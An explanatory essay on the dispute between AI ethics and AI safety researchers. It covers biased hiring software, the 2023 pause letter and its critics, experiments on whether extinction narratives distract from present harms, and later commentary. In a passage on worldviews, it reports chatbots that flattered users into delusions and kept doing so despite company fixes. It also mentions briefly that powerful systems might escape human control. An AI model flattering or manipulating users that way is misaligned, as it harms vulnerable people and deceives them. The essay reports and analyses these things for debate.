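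Piper could reply that "terrifyingly large" already allows for a difference in scale. The damage a mistake does depends partly on what people have connected the system to. A flaw that takes two stars off an applicant's rating could kill people in a system that controls weapons. Bias can also spread further than the word "bounded" suggests. According to Gao and colleagues, virtually all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from Workday. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. If many firms use the same biased program, it could count against the same people at all of them, while a prejudiced manager can turn them away from only one.

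The objection is stronger against the claim that the same remedies work for both problems. Amazon could run its tool, look at the results and abandon it. A court can compensate people wronged by an employer's software. Trial and error works while someone can still correct the mistake, and the safety camp fears that nobody could correct the mistakes of a powerful enough system.

### The pause letter

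Samuel wrote, in a single sentence, that worry about bias was "reason enough" to want AI slowed down until people had more technical know-how and regulation. Her article then described a plan from Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Cotra would stop making AI more powerful for five to ten years while society got used to it and experts did as much safety research as they usefully could. Developers would then make it slightly more powerful and wait again.

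Samuel spends much of the article answering people who think a slowdown is impossible or unwise. Some say nobody can stop a technology, but American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Others fear losing a race with China. Samuel replies that if one side makes AI safer, the other can adopt the improvements. Others say researchers need more advanced AI to learn how to make it safe, but she points out that they don't yet understand the models they have. These are good replies, but they have little to do with bias.

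*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a Future of Life Institute letter dated 22 March 2023, came just after Samuel's article. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check that developers followed them. The letter also called for new regulators, legal liability for harm caused by AI, watermarks to identify synthetic media, and public money for safety research. By early May, more than 27,000 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Gillian Hadfield, who had co-written the 2018 paper that called bias an alignment problem.

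The first work in the letter's footnotes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the paper by Emily Bender, Gebru and colleagues that led to Gebru's exit from Google. The paper encouraged researchers to look beyond ever larger language models. On 31 March, Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published an objection to the letter through DAIR, Gebru's research institute, though the paper might have suggested that they would support a pause.

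They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes them as saying that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed these recommendations. The dangers they listed were the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. According to the extracts in TechCrunch's *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*, they also wanted regulation that would require companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products put out.

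Their statement challenges the one-problem argument in two ways. DAIR's summary of the statement attributes AI's harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". If a company takes people's writing without permission to train a chatbot, and the chatbot works, the system has done what its makers wanted. The four also rejected the idea that society's only choice is "how fast to run". They wrote that companies had chosen this race for profit and that regulation should shape those choices. Slowing the race would still leave the companies to decide its direction.

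The pause also left out the systems that someone worried about bias would most want to stop. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the pause would not cover systems already on the market. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model that favored White names in Gao and colleagues' tests, was less powerful than GPT-4, so OpenAI could have kept selling it. A tool like Amazon's would have been far below the GPT-4 limit.

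Someone who worries only about bias still has a reason to slow some uses of AI, above all in hiring, lending and policing, until they have been properly tested. A halt in training larger models helps that person only if regulators use the time to deal with the smaller ones already in use. The pause letter's demands for auditing and liability might have led to that. But its threshold covered only systems that did not exist yet, and the Stochastic Parrots authors wanted rules for companies already selling AI systems.

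## Why the two sides quarrel

Piper attributed the hostility to scarcity. The public barely understood AI in 2022, so few outsiders could tell what either field was for, and people in both felt short of attention and money. Someone in that position will see even a rival's good project as a threat, because the grant or newspaper article might have gone to their own. This explanation doesn't assume that either camp is foolish or dishonest.

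She contrasted AI research with climate research, where those who study the damage warming does today don't fight with those who study what it will do later. She thought AI researchers could coexist in the same way.

The comparison with climate change holds to the extent that work on present harms and work on future harms share a cause and a remedy. Greenhouse gases drive both present and future warming, and cutting emissions reduces both. AI ethics and AI safety share some tools, but a rule that fixes hiring software would do little to stop a system that had escaped human control. People working on climate change also compete when they lack a shared remedy. A government that spends more on sea walls has less to spend on cutting emissions, and campaigners have argued over that balance for decades.

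Unlike climate researchers, who agree that future warming is coming, the two AI camps disagree about whether the future threat is likely. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) call the likelihood of AI that nobody can control arguably one of the root differences between the camps. The safety camp thinks someone will eventually be able to build it, while the ethics camp thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. An ethicist who believes this works on present harms while seeing grants go to a problem they consider very unlikely.

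### The year attention arrived

If scarcity of attention caused the quarrel, the quarrel should have eased in 2023, when attention surged after the release of ChatGPT. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public judges large risks, notes that existential risk from AI came up that year in the White House, in 10 Downing Street and in a speech by the President of the European Commission to the European Parliament. That November, the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

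The ethicists objected to the pause letter in March 2023, and the dispute then grew louder. In June a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later the *Washington Post* described extinction by AI as "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. By September, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) found "battles among deeply divided factions" beneath almost all the public declarations about AI.

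Attention also exposed divisions among people who feared the same thing. The pause letter asked for a six-month halt. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) reported that in the same weeks, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that the danger might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

Piper could answer that attention is not the same as understanding, and that the two groups were competing for limited room on the policy agenda in 2023. Governments were starting to write rules for AI, and a summit or a bill can cover only so many subjects. The groups had more to lose, and so more to fight over, once ministers were listening. This is probably part of the truth, but it makes her explanation hard to test, because it would fit whether the quarrel died down or got worse as attention grew.

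The blogger Steven Byrnes proposed a less generous explanation on the effective altruists' forum that September. In the title of his post, he called "X distracts from Y" a "thinly-disguised fight over group status/politics". Bristow and colleagues list this kind of remark among the reasons ethicists feel mistreated, since ethicists who raise a concern about people being harmed are told that they are really worried about their status.

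### What frightening headlines do to readers

Part of the distraction charge is that talk of extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this by showing people such talk in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The 10,800 participants included 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3.

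Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in how they were written. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.

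The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. A star marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses. Without that correction, you would expect a few results to look significant by chance.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
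| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, and in Study 1, immediate harms too. Only one result suggests distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought the immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, which just missed significance. This result did not recur in the larger Study 3, but that study had no British participants, so it can't rule out an effect in Britain.

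In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harm could mean the end of humanity.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a reader has a fixed amount of worry. But reading five headlines raised belief in AI's capacity for existential harm by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which might be too small a change to displace other worries. Years of coverage could have a different effect. Participants also didn't have to choose between the two kinds of harm, since they could rate both a nine.

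Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the article's title does. In the University of Zurich's announcement, she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the rationalist site LessWrong, treated the result as settling the matter, saying that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and it "simply is not true". Although the finding favored the safety camp, the post then attacked Hoes as disrespectful for calling the feared catastrophe "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result.

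### Research money and lawmakers' time

People may be able to worry about several AI risks at once, but budgets are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It sets the experiments beside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms harder to see.

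Ethicists complain mostly about these institutions. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethicists see the safety camp as better organized and better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential jobs, where they can shape how governments respond. Some in the safety camp dispute that there is any imbalance.

Even a clear imbalance in funding would not prove that one field had taken the other's money. A donor who funds alignment research out of fear of extinction might otherwise have funded work on pandemics rather than AI ethics. The two fields compete more directly when a university has one post to fill in AI policy, or when a legislative committee has one session left before it must report.

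Policymakers who give extinction risk less priority do not necessarily give the ethics camp's concerns more. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice?* recounts that the British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although a Lords committee would not rule out catastrophe. The near-term security risks it named were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation, but not biased lending or the treatment of workers.

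In another version of the charge, talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment in the industry and so speeds up the harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into premises and casts doubt on most of them. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, which then gave people more reason to fear what companies would build. The article does grant that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could draw attention away from present harms. This is the part of the charge that ethicists such as Timnit Gebru care most about.

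### Never one group, or never two

Emily Bender rejected the idea of a split in her July 2023 post *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. She argued that the two groups had never been one.

The history supports her view. Bristow and colleagues trace the ethics camp to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. The safety camp's questions go back to mid-twentieth-century work on controlling machines, and a community worried about existential risk later took them up. Piper describes two factions working to prevent AI's dangers, which suggests a common project that broke down. If there was no such project, the two camps were never united, and more attention would not reunite them.

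Bender also offered an explanation for what the safety camp worries about. She wrote that elites are unlikely to suffer harm from AI "unless everyone else on the planet does first". That may well be why some comfortable people find extinction more gripping than credit scoring, but that has no bearing on whether they are wrong. The camps' separate origins can't by themselves explain the hostility, since most fields with nothing in common ignore each other. These two came into conflict when both wanted influence over the same companies and laws.

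Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas make the opposite complaint, that the two-camp picture is a false binary with too few groups in it. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether publishing a model's code and data is dangerous, whether AI companies' power is undemocratic, and whether a race between countries is inevitable. Someone's answer to one question doesn't determine their answers to the others. The open-source community, national regulators, investors and people outside rich countries all have views that fit neither camp.

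They fear what political scientists call ideological sorting, in which opinions on separate questions become fixed in two bundles and each person has to pick one. Sorted groups find it easier to stereotype each other. They also produce fewer "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side and so make it easier for their own side to listen. Piper's 2022 article included two, Jack Clark and Meredith Whittaker, who each conceded part of a charge against their own field.

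The paper is persuasive about individuals, but it does not resolve the dispute. It finds that the two camps disagree about values as well as about uncontrollable AI. The safety camp tends to count everyone equally, including people not yet born, and wants to protect as many as possible. The ethics camp gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens, so a researcher from each camp could agree on every probability and still spend a grant differently.

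Bristow and colleagues also report that, before cooperating, some ethicists would want the safety camp to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies whether or not the danger is real. Such talk makes their products sound impressive, helps them recruit, and can steer regulators toward hypothetical systems and away from the ones on sale. The request seems reasonable, since even a true warning can be useful to a company, but anger between the camps may make the admission harder to get. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals, and did not name the people who commented on their drafts.

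### Two stories about the future

In September 2025, Sigal Samuel took up the idea that such disputes are partly about values. In her Vox article, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, she describes reading two accounts of AI's future and finding each convincing until she turned to the other. She compares this to the drawing that can look like either a rabbit or a duck. Samuel is used to weighing an argument against its rival, but she found it hard to hold both accounts in mind at once and concluded that they were two worldviews.

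She uses "worldview" to mean a set of interlocking parts that form one story about the world: basic assumptions, evidence and methods for interpreting it, ways of making predictions, and values. A reader who sees only the finished story can miss a faulty assumption or a value they don't share.

Samuel's two sides differ from Piper's. One side is the "doomers", above all Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who mean the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. Yudkowsky has put the odds of that outcome at 99.5%, and Soares told Samuel "above 95 percent". They want all work on superintelligence to stop, and Yudkowsky despairs of even well-meant safety research, which much of the safety camp does for a living.

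Samuel calls the people on the other side "normalists". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI can transform society, as electricity and the internet did, without becoming something like a separate species. Samuel summarizes this view as the belief that people will adapt and that, with safety research and the right rules, nothing truly catastrophic will happen. Many ethicists share the doubts about superintelligence. But those who think AI companies are exploiting workers and taking people's writing may not be reassured by the claim that people will adapt, so the ethics camp doesn't fit neatly on this side either.

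Her definition is still useful for the older quarrel. She describes chatbots that flattered some users into delusions, convincing them that they were messiahs or had invented a new kind of math. Nobody trained the chatbots to do this, and they kept flattering people after companies tried to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from such cases that nobody knows how to control what these systems learn. An ethicist could conclude from the same cases that a company put a harmful product on sale. Both accounts rest on the same facts, and more cases like these would strengthen both.

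The values can be hard to see. Yudkowsky still wants superintelligence one day, because he thinks humanity will need it to settle another solar system before the sun dies. Readers who don't care about settling the galaxy may accept his warning, but they have less reason to want anyone ever to try building superintelligence again.

Samuel's headline goes too far. Yudkowsky and Soares do make arguments, and she calls many of them "alarmingly compelling". A worldview can also lead to predictions that turn out wrong. Treating the dispute as a clash of outlooks explains why it wasn't settled in 2023, but both sides should still look at what AI systems do next.

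She also asks whether people need a different story. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the 2026 comparison of the two fields' papers, had offered one in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The usual picture of an AI catastrophe is "decisive," meaning that a superintelligent system wipes out humanity or permanently cripples it. Kasirzadeh describes a second, "accumulative" route, in which smaller harms, the ones people usually file under ethics, build up until they pass a critical threshold. If this is right, an ethicist working on disinformation or surveillance may also be working on existential risk, even without believing in superintelligence. That would give the two camps a reason to care about each other's work that Piper's account of scarcity and Samuel's account of worldviews leave out, though it wouldn't settle which harm a funder should address first.

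### Allies and opponents in 2026

Critics still charge that talk of AI doom distracts from other harms. On 14 September 2026, six days after Piper's article on the companies' plan to automate their own research, The Intercept published Natasha Lennard's *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. According to its summary, the choice between apocalypse and redemption "asks us to ignore data centers and AI war machines" while executives get rich. Three days earlier, in Semafor's *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, Reed Albergotti had warned that blind belief in AI doom means missing risks such as economic or social upheaval. In October, in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Nicholas Grossman called AI's problems "widespread and multiplying" but said that none involved a "digital demon that kills us all".

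Piper's 2022 article was about researchers who resented other researchers, but the target has since shifted to the AI industry. Lennard's headline blames chief executives, and Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, presents extinction as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". The companies may have found the story useful, but they didn't invent it, since Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

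Piper's 2026 call for regulation targets the same executives, but she takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously, while Lennard thinks talk of that danger helps the executives. They could support some of the same laws and still disagree about how to argue for them.

The two sides also have a common opponent. In March 2026, Vox described a divide within the AI industry, with "accelerationists" at one end who want AI's abilities to grow as fast as possible and regard safety concerns as overhyped. The difference between a rule for hiring software and a rule for superintelligence looks smaller next to people who want almost no restraint. Researchers had already cooperated on narrower demands. Bristow and colleagues cite open letters on sexual deepfakes and on legal protection for independent AI testers.

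Another reason for campaigners to combine the two sets of concerns is that the prospect of extinction doesn't seem to move many people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) attribute this to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth, and the difficulty of connecting the end of humanity with their own lives. They argue, from earlier evidence and their own tests of messages on 1,063 people, that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. A safety campaigner who takes this advice will talk about present harms. An ethicist may welcome the help, or may suspect that the campaigner is using those harms to recruit people for a different cause.
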